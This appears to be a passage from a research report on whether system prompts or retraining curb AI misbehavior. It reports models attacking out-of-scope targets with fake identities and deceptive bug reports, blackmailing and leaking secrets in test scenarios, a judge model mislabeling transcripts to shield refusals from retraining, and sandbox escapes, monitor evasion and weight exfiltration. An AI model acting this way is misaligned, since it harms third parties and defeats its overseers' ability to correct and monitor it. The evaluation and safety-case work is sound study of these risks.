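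AISI's result seems to reflect worse on Mythos 5 than Anthropic's, where a single statement of fact led the model to drop its original plan. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result, before the model had published anything. AISI spread its facts through a long summary of an attack already under way, and the plans in that summary still included further attack steps. Nobody has reported a replay that separately varies the statement's position, its wording and the stage of the attack.

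AISI's system prompt for the test included the advice "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work", which is sensible for a hacking exercise but may also have encouraged the model to look for targets elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues could have tested this by deleting the sentence and rerunning the task, but they edited only the summary.

Models that abandoned the attack typically did not undo their earlier actions. In the replayed run, the agent had already posted a deceptive bug report for the maintainer to act on. A late instruction can limit further damage, but someone else may have to repair what the agent has already done.

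Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that unsanctioned actions affected real people and organizations in nine of AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). This was harsher than its September finding about its own incidents, which was that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions.

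### How far the replay rates carry over

A replay starts with a history that the model did not write in that session and cannot change. If that history contains a long series of reckless steps, the model may continue them partly to stay consistent. Anthropic acknowledges that this may explain some of the misbehavior in its replays. An instruction that fails when added in the middle of an attack might have prevented the attack if given at the start, so replays could underestimate how well the same instruction would work in a system prompt.

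Simulated tool results may raise or lower the rates. A model that notices something artificial may be more likely to attack, or it may recognize the test and behave well. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay results because the model so often suspected a simulation. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of simulated tool results in only 9% of AISI's replays, so its results are easier to interpret.

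Both organizations used language models to classify the outcomes. Anthropic's researchers read flagged outputs but could not check them all, and they are more confident in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates. A grader that is slightly too strict or too lenient will usually be so in both conditions, so the drop from 69% to 23% for Opus 4.7 is more reliable than either number.

Hindsight is a more serious obstacle to counting these edits as safeguards. The researchers knew exactly which action to prevent and when it would come. Nobody could have stated in the original prompt that the host was live, because a tester who knew about the open connection would have closed it. The operator's note to Opus 4.7 likewise depended on knowing that the model would find that company. But a careful tester could have included a general rule about scope and a way to quit without foreseeing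 any particular incident. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the scope in every prompt and to confirm that each task has a solution.

### Replacing the model

Anthropic also tested whether newer models would do better without added instructions. In one-turn replays of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. The newer models did roughly as well on their own as Mythos 5 did with a reminder directly in front of it, although Anthropic measured stopping differently in the two experiments. But on the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost always went ahead.

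For a fuller comparison, Anthropic built simulated hacking challenges that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope, and ran each model from the beginning. It counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. It also built tasks in other kinds of technical work that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

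| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempt to leave sandbox (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

The fall from 82% to about a third is large, but it doesn't cleanly measure what a weight-level fix can achieve. Mythos 5 was unusually bad, and its successors returned to roughly the range of earlier models. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had rates of only 21% and 22% in the first test. In that test, the newer models also did severe harm only when they said, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

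Mythos 5.1's rate depended heavily on the test. It was 33% in Anthropic's simulation and 0.3% in AISI's. These results don't conflict, because AISI counted a narrower range of actions and Anthropic used an investigator that actively tried to bring out bad behavior.

The newer models may also have behaved better because they recognized the test. Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of AISI's simulation runs, while newer Claude models considered this far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement came from training and how much from awareness of being tested. Whether a developer retrains a model or edits its prompt,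 the lower failure rate may not hold outside the test.

The best evidence for training comes from an experiment in which Anthropic controlled the starting point. It took a version of Mythos 5 from partway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a wider set of tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. Some of these rewarded the model only for accepting that a task was impossible. A grader scored biased reasoning (bending the evidence to justify an action) from 1 (best) to 10. The average was about 5.2 at the starting point, 4.1 in the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 after the extra training. These scores cover 12 scenarios chosen because they elicited biased reasoning, and measure how the model reasoned rather than how often it did harm.

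Anthropic had early versions of some of these tasks when it made Mythos 5. It trained one version of the model with them and one without, and released the one without, which its employees found much more usable. In alignment evaluations before release, this version did slightly worse than the other, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs and too small to change the decision. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

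### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to a failure of the harness and of operations than a failure of alignment, Forkast reports. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took them to believe it. By August 31, it had concluded that the incidents also involved two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It still had open questions about what the models had understood.

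In its September assessment, Anthropic called the models' behavior misaligned and said it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. The replays contributed to this change. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it sincerely thought the internet was fake, evidence that the internet was real should have changed what the model did, but it mostly changed only what the model said. A last-minute reminder did work, but Anthropic did not judge the model more favorably for that and treated the reminder's rapid loss of effect as a further sign of the problem.

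Anthropic kept its wider conclusion about the products. It considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and it regards the incidents as more severe cases of problems it had already described in system cards. It also tested the other layers and found that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have stopped all three of the incidents it studied in depth. The harm claim about those products can still hold, but the model claim is much weaker because the incidents occurred in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before a release, with prompts it had no reason to regard as unusual.

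One of the layers, Anthropic's offline monitor, depended on the model's honesty. The monitor reviews transcripts after the fact, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the rate rose to about 50%. The bias that helped the model disregard evidence also misled a safeguard meant to catch it, so the two failures were not independent.

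Anthropic says that its pre-release audit gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The audit had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. This undercuts the original conclusion, because the evidence did not cover the conditions in which the model failed. Anthropic already had some of the missing evidence. It found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations, most of which it had run to measure what its models could do. Until then, it had only run automated reviews on a sample of such transcripts. Anthropic has since added simulations based on the summer's incidents to its standard audit and is adapting its tests to cover impossible tasks, groups of agents and runs of thousands of turns.

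## Controlled experiments on how far instructions reduce misbehavior

In a controlled experiment, researchers keep the model and the task the same, change the instructions, and run each version many times. The model has its instructions from the start, whereas replays test an instruction as a late correction.

### Blackmail and espionage in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to email at invented companies to see whether they would act against their employers. In the best-known scenario, as AlgeriaTech News describes it, a model learns that the company is about to replace it and that an executive is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and in 37% after researchers added explicit prohibitions to its prompt. In a corporate espionage scenario, the prohibitions lowered the rate only from 96% to 75%.

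The instructions therefore prevented about three fifths of the blackmail and a fifth of the espionage. This favors the masking reading, because the models still misbehaved under a rule they had from the start. It also counts against the correction reading, which depends on a model stopping when someone with authority forbids something. The Jerusalem Post, citing TechCrunch, reports that the models behaved more dangerously when they concluded that the situation was real, so a fix that works in an obviously artificial test may be less effective in use.

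In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain how Anthropic now understands these results. At the time, most of Claude's safety training consisted of chats with users, without tool use. They think that when the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, treating the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and doing what an AI in such a story would do. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude. A customer who renames the assistant for branding might unknowingly weaken its good behavior in the same way.

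### One instruction in 22 models

*From 8B to Frontier* extends the experiment to 22 models from nine developers. It covers blackmail, leaking confidential documents, and a scenario it calls murder, in which an executive is stuck in an overheating server room and the model can cancel the emergency call. Ten models faced the leaking and murder scenarios. The researchers compared the standard prompt with four variations. One added the instruction "do not jeopardize human safety". The others told the model that a compliance team would review its actions, that no human would review them, or that all strategies were acceptable. The researchers ran each condition 100 times and had GPT-4o classify the responses. They collected about 7,000 responses, which implies that they ran only about a fifth of the 330 possible combinations of model, harm and prompt.

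The table gives blackmail rates for some of the models.

| Model | Standard prompt | With the safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |

The instruction that prevented most of GPT-4.1's blackmail had no measurable effect on DeepSeek Chat. This supports one claim of the correction reading, that responsiveness to instructions is a property of the model and varies between models. Developers therefore can't rely on reusing a fix, because an instruction that worked on one model may do nothing on its predecessor or successor.

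A model's default behavior can also get worse while its response to instructions improves. Across four DeepSeek models, the blackmail rate under the standard prompt rose from 72% to 99%, but the two newest responded to the safety instruction better than the oldest. V4 Flash would be safer than DeepSeek Chat for a customer who includes the safety instruction, but less safe for one who leaves it out.

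The same sentence affected V4 Pro's behaviors unevenly. It cut leaking from 54% to 12% and murder from 91% to between 10% and 13%, but blackmail only to 64%. The study suggests that DeepSeek trained the model mainly against the more severe harms. The wording may also matter, since "human safety" clearly covers leaving someone to die but less clearly covers blackmail, although that would not explain the drop in leaking. When the prompt instead described all strategies as acceptable, V4 Pro leaked every time. A business could write such a line in good faith. Because the leak rate ranged from 12% to 100% depending on the prompt, no single figure describes how often this model leaks.

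A model's rate of one harmful behavior also does not predict its rate of another. Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed anyone, apparently because it could not carry out the plan, but it leaked secrets in 49% of runs and let the executive die in 11%. A developer who fixes one behavior with a prompt and retests only that behavior could easily miss the others.

Telling a model about oversight had a smaller effect than forbidding harm. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate was 71% when it expected a review and 95% when it expected none. The study interprets such gaps as strategic behavior by models that act better when watched, but acknowledges that a model may instead take the notice of a review as a hint to be careful. V4 Pro's results fit the strategic account poorly, because expecting a review did not reduce its leaking below the usual level. It leaked in 65% of runs when it expected a review, 87% when it expected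 none, and 54% when the prompt did not mention review.

The effect of instructions also varied in other experiments. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which automatically generates test scenarios for agents, compares a prompt that encourages trust with one that warns of danger. The warning reduced unsafe behavior in most models, but in the category the researchers call robustness, it had little effect on most of them. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes simulations with groups of ten agents in 16 languages. The researchers gave some of the agents a safety instruction of about 200 tokens, always in English, and found that its effect reversed in some languages.

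### Why newer models score zero

*From 8B to Frontier* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 misbehaved in 0% or 1% of runs under every prompt tested, including the one that permitted all strategies. For a condition with no failures in 100 runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. A claim about a model needs this kind of evidence, in which the result holds as the prompt varies, though five prompts are a small sample of what customers write. The result also suggests that training reduced misbehavior to a level that the 2025 prohibitions could not reach.

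However, Sonnet 4.6 consistently identified the scenario as a test, and a reader of the study suggested that this might account for its good behavior. Anthropic has tested this idea on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*). That is far below Claude Opus 4's 96%, so awareness of the test probably explains only a small part of the improvement. But a 7% rate would be unacceptable in a product, and the ordinary test did not detect it.

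Newer models may also have read about the scenario, which Anthropic published in 2025. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by running most of their experiments on models whose pretraining ended before then.

A published test can also mislead in the other direction. Researchers reworded an insider-trading scenario published in 2024 in 200 ways without changing its meaning, and ran each version 100 times per model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. Llama 3.3 went along with the insider trading in more than 85% of runs with the published wording but in about 1% with shorter versions. Qwen 3 went from 0% on much shorter versions to about 30% on versions only slightly shorter than the original. The researchers suspect that the models fail more often on the published text because it was in their training data, but they have not shown this. Length may be part of the cause, since versions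 of about the original length also raised the failure rate. In either case, a developer who tested a prompt fix only on the published wording would learn very little about how the fix works elsewhere.

### One sentence about what a label is for

Lynch and colleagues looked for failures that the old scenarios no longer reveal. They had an auditing model simulate workplaces and ran each finished scenario 20 times per model. A model that failed in none of its 20 runs on a scenario could still have a true failure rate of up to 14% on it. The researchers also adjusted the scenarios against particular models until they found something interesting, and they warn against ranking models by the results.

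Small changes to a scenario also affected the model's behavior here. In one scenario, a model working inside Anthropic discovers that the company has misreported a safety result. Claude Opus 4.5 sent confidential material outside the company more often in early versions, in which a human colleague was more active. In the final version it did so in none of 20 runs, although in one transcript it gave a hesitant employee the evidence and drafted the message she posted.

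The researchers' best-controlled experiment changed a single sentence. A judge model read transcripts in which Claude had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and labeled whether Claude had complied with the operator. The accurate label was always "non-compliant". There were 18 transcripts, and each percentage comes from 90 calls to one model under one prompt.

In the standard version, the researchers told the judge that developers would use transcripts labeled non-compliant to train such behavior out of future models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls, and Claude Mythos Preview in 85.6%. In some of their written reasoning, the models acknowledged the refusal and then chose "compliant" to protect it. When the researchers instead said that training would discourage whatever the judge labeled compliant, the rates fell to 3.3% and 16.7%. GPT-5.5 was wrong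 in only 11.1% of calls in the standard version, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

Reversing the sentence cut Mythos Preview's error rate from 74.4% to 3.3%, but it also made the accurate label the one that protected the refusals, so the judge could be accurate without acting against its preference. The experiment shows that the preference exists and what brings it out, which favors the masking reading. Deleting the sentence, which a developer would be more likely to try, left Mythos Preview wrong in 27.8% of calls.

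The researchers also tried an additive fix, a stricter definition under which any refusal counts as non-compliance, whatever its motive. In the standard version, this worked well for Opus 4.8, which then labeled 92.2% of transcripts correctly. Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7% of calls, but mainly because it gave no usable label in 75.6% of them. Of the 22 labels it did give, 6 were wrong. Declining is much better than lying, and Anthropic permits it. Still, a developer who tracked only the number of wrong labels would greatly overestimate how much the new definition had improved this judge's accuracy.

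One change in the measured error rate came from the token limit, not the prompt's wording. The researchers first measured Opus 4.8's error rate at 50.0% with a limit of 10,000 tokens per call, but many calls hit the limit before the model reached its label. When they raised the limit to 32,000 tokens, the measured rate rose to 74.4%.

### Honesty instructions in xAI's model cards

Developers rarely publish a safety result both with and without a particular instruction, but xAI did in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). It used MASK, a test of lying under pressure, to measure the effect of adding a few lines that asked the model to answer truthfully and to briefly remind users of the truth if they requested false information.

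| Grok 4 Fast | Lying without the lines | Lying with them |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 47% | 21% |
| Without reasoning | 63% | 54% |

The lines reduced lying by more than half when the model reasoned before answering, but by only about a seventh when it did not. In xAI's tests of the larger Grok 4, the model's reasoning sometimes mentioned acting honestly, which suggests that the model needs to reason to apply such an instruction. A customer who turns reasoning off to save time would lose most of the benefit, even with the same prompt.

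This is good evidence for the correction reading in products that include the lines, but xAI's own prompt apparently didn't. The model card is inconsistent about this. In one passage xAI describes an honesty instruction as a measure it had implemented, but elsewhere it says that the deployed prompt contains no explicit instruction against deception and recommends that developers add one if truthfulness matters to them. Even with the added lines, the model without reasoning lied more often than xAI's 50% limit for deployment, which is quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

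xAI took a different approach to refusals. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes a fixed safety text that the company puts at the start of every prompt, ahead of anything a customer writes. xAI used the text in training, in every evaluation and in every deployment, and found that it reduced the amount of training the model needed. The prompt and the weights are then two parts of one fix. The tests do not reveal how the weights behave alone, but customers never use them alone either, so a configuration claim covers more of what customers actually use than it would if they could leave the text out. It did not make the model honest. Grok Code Fast 1 lied on 71.9% of MASK questions, which xAI attributed partly to safety training that teaches the model to answer everything outside a list of prohibited activities. The company was not seriously concerned, because it expected people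 to use the model for coding.

A model that follows instructions better can also be easier to misuse. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a lying rate of 27%, down from 43% for Grok 4, and says better instruction-following may be one reason. But in an audit of agent tasks, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 18% of cases normally and in 32% when the system prompt encouraged it. Grok 4's rate was 16% either way. xAI calls the increase a side effect of following system prompts better. The direct prompt in *HumanAgencyBench* had a similar effect on milder behavior.

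xAI's later *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a much lower dishonesty rate of 1.90%, but on a version of MASK that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. Some of the lying in the older results may therefore have been role-play, and the published numbers are not enough to determine how much of the improvement came from the model.

### Competing rules and disguised requests

Most of these experiments test one added instruction in a short, fresh task, but products usually accumulate rules as new problems arise. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added between one and 20 simple rules to the system prompt of a text-adventure game. Each rule required certain text under a certain condition. They ran 100 tests on each of five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. All five followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew, even though the conversations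 were short and nobody was trying to trick the models.

When a product needs all its rules to hold at once, some decline in full compliance is expected as rules are added, even if the model follows each rule equally reliably. A model that follows each of 20 rules 90% of the time, independently, follows all of them only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The prompts that Mu and colleagues collected from two public collections of custom assistants contained about five rules on average. The models they tested are old, and newer ones can probably manage more rules, but a developer who repeatedly patches a prompt should still retest the earlier patches.

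Mu and colleagues also found that models sometimes follow a constraint in a user's message but not the same constraint in a system prompt. Anthropic's replays put the scope reminder in a user message, where it worked immediately but wore off quickly. Even that immediate success may not carry over to a system prompt. Training on realistic examples improved adherence considerably, which supports the correction reading in the same way as OpenAI's later finding about long runs.

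Users can also get a model to disregard its instructions. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) gave 20 open-weight models system prompts that restricted them to one job, such as booking medical appointments, and then asked them questions on other subjects. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 235B and Gemma 3 27B refused 70%, 99% and 94% of these questions, respectively, when asked directly. They refused only 4%, 29% and 18% when the researchers reworded the questions to look like part of the job.

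The questions were harmless, so the results measure how well a model keeps to its assigned scope, not how dangerous it is. They still suggest that developers could overestimate a fix if they test it only on plain requests, since Qwen 3 handles those almost perfectly but fails on most disguised ones. Reminding the models of their system prompt raised Llama 3.3's score by 41% and the smaller Qwen 3 30B's by 27%. Instructions can therefore recover some of the lost performance, but a prompt that works on cooperative users may not work on persistent ones.

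Customers' own rules may be even less effective. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, cites several studies in which models followed developer-defined values more reliably than user-defined ones. If that holds generally, a developer cannot establish that a customer's safety instruction will work by showing that its own does.

### When retraining is also a patch

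The masking reading assumes that training changes a model more deeply than a prompt does. Kutasov and colleagues tested how deeply training changes a model, starting from Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The average rate was 22%.

They first generated scenarios much like those in the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained on them. The rate fell only to 15%. They then produced a better set of responses by asking the model, in the system prompt, to think about its ethics and to act openly within established rules. They deleted this request before training, so the model learned to respond as if it were there. This training cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind cut it to about 1%. Both sets of transcripts showed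 good behavior, but the second more often included the model's reasons for it.

This method combines the two kinds of fix. The researchers wrote an instruction, collected the responses it produced, and trained the model on them. The model no longer needs the instruction, so customers who leave it out are still protected. But training on responses to one kind of scenario does not ensure the model will behave well in another.

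Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. The researchers consider this kind of training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it.

Anthropic had already released models with this kind of patch: Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the only production models it trained on these imitation scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate dropped to nearly zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. Its blackmail also returned when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested.

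Training on data unlike the test worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice, so the model itself never has a chance to misbehave. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of imitation scenarios, and the resulting model also did best on overall misbehavior in the separate audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

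In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, and the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related runs, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic ran all these experiments on its own small and medium-sized models, and its audits cover a limited range of situations. Even so, the results weaken the assumption that a fix in the weights must go deeper than one in the prompt. How deep it goes depends on what the training teaches, and testing the model in situations unlike the original failure would show this.

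Changing the weights also carries a risk that editing one product's prompt does not, because it affects every configuration that uses the model. OpenAI's goblins spread this way. In a more serious example, *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained a model on records of agents doing tasks under harmless instructions. The model's rate of leaking rose from 4.6% to 11.0% when Claude produced the records and to 15.5% when Gemini did, although both worked from the same instructions and tasks. Its blackmail rate stayed near zero, so a developer who checked the new weights only for blackmail would have missed the change.

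## How much credit a safety case can give a system prompt

Either editing a prompt or retraining a model can lower a measured rate of misbehavior. A safety case must use that measurement to support a claim about a product in use. How much a system prompt can contribute depends on which part of the argument it supports.

### How a safety case combines its claims

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework that much later work on AI safety cases builds on. It defines a safety case as an argument that a system, running in a specific setting for a limited period, has a probability of causing a catastrophe below an acceptable threshold, for example 0.1%. The system includes the models and the software and people around them. The developer describes the system, lists the outcomes it must not cause, and justifies any assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody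 can steal the weights. The developer then divides the system into smaller parts, for example one agent and the classifier that monitors it, and argues first that each part is unlikely to cause a forbidden outcome alone, then that the parts are unlikely to cause one together.

Clymer and colleagues sort the available arguments into four kinds: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgment of a credible AI adviser.

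In a control argument, the developer assumes that some models are doing their best to cause harm and shows that the restrictions would stop them. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer instead tests how a model behaves in many circumstances and argues that it will keep behaving that way after release.

A system prompt belongs in a trustworthiness argument. Clymer and colleagues list properties that could support such an argument, the first being that the model never egregiously disobeys its developer's rules. A developer who could establish this could then write other safety requirements into the rules. The same prompt adds nothing to a control argument, because a model doing its best to cause harm will ignore an instruction not to.

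Developers may have to rely more on trustworthiness as models improve. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that inability and control both require a model's abilities to stay below some threshold, so both will fail for sufficiently advanced systems. It defines trustworthiness as reliably intended behavior "under the deployment conditions specified in the safety case". A developer can include a system prompt among those conditions, but the trustworthiness claim then holds only where the prompt is present.

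### What Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview rests on

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* considers six ways in which Claude Mythos Preview, used inside the company, could later contribute to serious harm. For each one, Anthropic lists the factors that make the harm unlikely and rates how much each factor helps.

| Possible harm | Model unlikely to try | Monitoring and review | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
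| Doing safety research badly on purpose, in many small ways | Moderate | Weak | Staff do not fully trust its work (moderate); training rewards good work on similar tasks (weak) |
| Sabotaging a few important experiments | Moderate | Moderate | Staff do not fully trust its work (weak) |
| Planting backdoors in code | Moderate | Moderate | Other security tools (moderate) |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderate | Weak | Better safeguards in future (weak) |
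| Copying weights to an outside server and running there | Moderate | Weak | Limited damage even if it succeeds (moderate); weight security and blocking (weak) |
| Running an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company | Weak | Weak | Unlikely to misuse such a copy (moderate); monitoring of computing use (weak) |

This case relies more on the model's alignment than on any single safeguard. Anthropic rates alignment as a moderate factor for five of the six harms, and monitoring as moderate for only two. The exception for alignment is the unmonitored copy, which Mythos Preview might start simply to get around a permission or a usage limit while finishing a task.

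None of the 21 factors is a system prompt. Anthropic mentions system prompts only as a means of attack, when it considers whether the model might put a malicious one into a widely used internal tool.

The safeguards outside the model have serious weaknesses too. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring, and the monitors caught almost none of the attacks that used the best human-designed strategy. Anthropic believed Mythos Preview was unlikely to find such strategies, partly because the model did not know how the monitoring worked. Anthropic also thought the model could probably bypass at least one of the two measures protecting its most autonomous internal uses: sandboxes and classifiers that block actions. But these safeguards fail because of what a model knows or can do, so they can still work when a model is willing to do harm.

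### Why a prompt is not an independent layer

Suppose an agent must not delete customer records. Its developer can run it under an account without permission to delete them, or write "do not delete customer records" in the system prompt. The permission limit works whatever the model is trying to do, as long as the model cannot get around it, but the instruction works only if the model understands it, still gives it weight when deciding whether to delete a record, and complies.

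The alignment claim in a safety case is roughly that the model respects the kind of limits a system prompt might state. A prompt that states such a limit cannot serve as a backup for that claim, because it depends on the same willingness to follow limits. If the claim is false, the prompt is likely to fail in the same situations.

Clymer and colleagues consider an agent whose actions pass through other models acting as watchdogs, and warn that a jailbreak, an input crafted to make a model break its rules, could corrupt the agent and the watchdogs together. They call this arrangement "particularly dubious" because the agent and its watchdogs see many of the same inputs. A system prompt is more closely tied to the agent than a watchdog is, because the agent's own weights produce any effect the prompt has.

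*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers the extreme case of ten safety techniques whose failures are perfectly correlated. If each fails 10% of the time, all ten fail together 10% of the time, whereas ten independent techniques would all fail together once in ten billion times. A mediocre technique that fails at different times from the others can therefore add more protection than a good one that fails along with them. For an agent that already follows instructions well, a fairly unreliable permission check may add more protection than a better-worded sentence in the system prompt.

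The reply is that the dependence is only partial. Many bad actions happen because a model has misread what its instructions allow, and it would respect a clear limit if it had one. In Anthropic's replays, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly assumed that it had permission to test a real company, and a forceful note from the operator stopped it every time. A prompt that prevents such errors reduces real harm, even if it would not restrain a model with bad goals. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic wrote that its tests had relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. It said it had also needed explicit boundaries in the prompt, checks that the sandbox was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene in real time.

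Prompt edits are also useful as a backup. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* recommends holding some methods in reserve for when conditions change, and a quick prompt edit fits that description. A safety case that relies on this backup also needs evidence that somebody would notice a failure in time.

### From a hundredfold reduction to seventeenfold

All the figures here are invented. An agent takes a bad action in 2% of sessions when it has no safety instruction and in 0.02% when it has one. The instruction appears to make the agent a hundred times safer, the same ratio that OpenAI reported for its production setup. But in 5% of sessions the instruction does no work, because a software fault has dropped it, a user has talked the model out of it, or the model has lost track of it during a long task. The overall rate is

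0.95 × 0.02% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.019% + 0.1% = 0.119%

The instruction therefore reduces bad actions by a factor of about 17 (2 ÷ 0.119). About 84% of the remaining bad actions happen in the 5% of sessions where the instruction is not working.

Better wording can hardly help at this point. Even if the instruction worked perfectly whenever it was active, the overall rate would still be 0.1%, a twentyfold reduction. In general, the reduction cannot exceed 1/*m*, where *m* is the share of sessions in which the instruction is inactive. To achieve a fiftyfold reduction with the original wording, the developer would have to lower *m* from 5% to about 1%. The developer should therefore work on delivering the prompt reliably before rewriting it.

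The calculation assumes that sessions without a working instruction are no more dangerous than the rest, but they may be. Models lose track of instructions mostly on long tasks, and users who try to override a prompt often want something it forbids. Suppose that without any instruction the agent would take a bad action in 10% of those sessions and 2% of the others, or 2.4% overall. With an instruction, the overall rate is about 0.52%, so the reduction shrinks to less than fivefold.

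A permission check that blocks 99% of bad actions also works in sessions where the prompt has failed. Adding this check to the original example lowers the overall rate from 0.119% to about 0.0012%, provided it is equally good at stopping every kind of bad action.

Multiplying a prompt's effect by a monitor's catch rate is risky because monitors usually catch some kinds of bad action more reliably than others. Suppose that the 2% consists of 1.99% in which the agent misunderstands its task and acts openly, and 0.01% in which it knowingly breaks a rule and hides it. A monitor catches 95% of the open errors and 20% of the hidden violations, so without the prompt it misses about 5.4% of all bad actions. The prompt, now working in every session, prevents 99.5% of the open errors and none of the hidden violations, which leaves a bad-action rate of about 0.02%, as before.

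Multiplying 0.02% by 5.4% gives an estimate of about 0.0011% for the share of sessions in which bad actions get past both safeguards. The true figure is about 0.0085%, roughly eight times higher, because hidden violations now make up half of the remaining bad actions and the monitor misses most of them. The prompt has still reduced undetected bad actions by a useful factor of about 13, but a safety case that claimed a factor of 100 would be wrong.

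### The dispute over prompts as safety evidence

*Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, Tech Policy Press, 2026) argues that system prompts are weak evidence of safety. Its main concern is that a regulator who reads prompts will certify what a developer intended and miss what the system does. The effect of an instruction varies with its phrasing, its format, the length of the context and the model. People can also disagree about what words such as "truth-seeking" and "neutral" mean, and a model responds to them through patterns it learned in training, which may not match anyone's interpretation. A developer could also publish a prompt written to please a regulator while steering the model by other means, such as fine-tuning.

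*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from research in which models failed to follow their system prompts consistently, particularly over several turns or when the instructions were complex. It also notes that a model's training may limit how much a prompt can change its behavior, which can protect users from a bad prompt but also make a good one less effective.

*AISPA* (2026) relies more on reading the prompt itself. It proposes that before release, developers submit their system prompts to independent auditors, who would keep them confidential and check them for manipulation, conflicts of interest and missing safeguards. It argues that even a well-aligned model can act against its users if a prompt tells it, for example, to put engagement ahead of accuracy.

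These positions are more compatible than they seem. Reading a prompt is much more useful for finding defeaters than for supporting a safety claim. An auditor who finds an instruction to manipulate users has good reason to distrust the product without running a single test, but learns very little from an instruction to be honest, since the model may not follow it.

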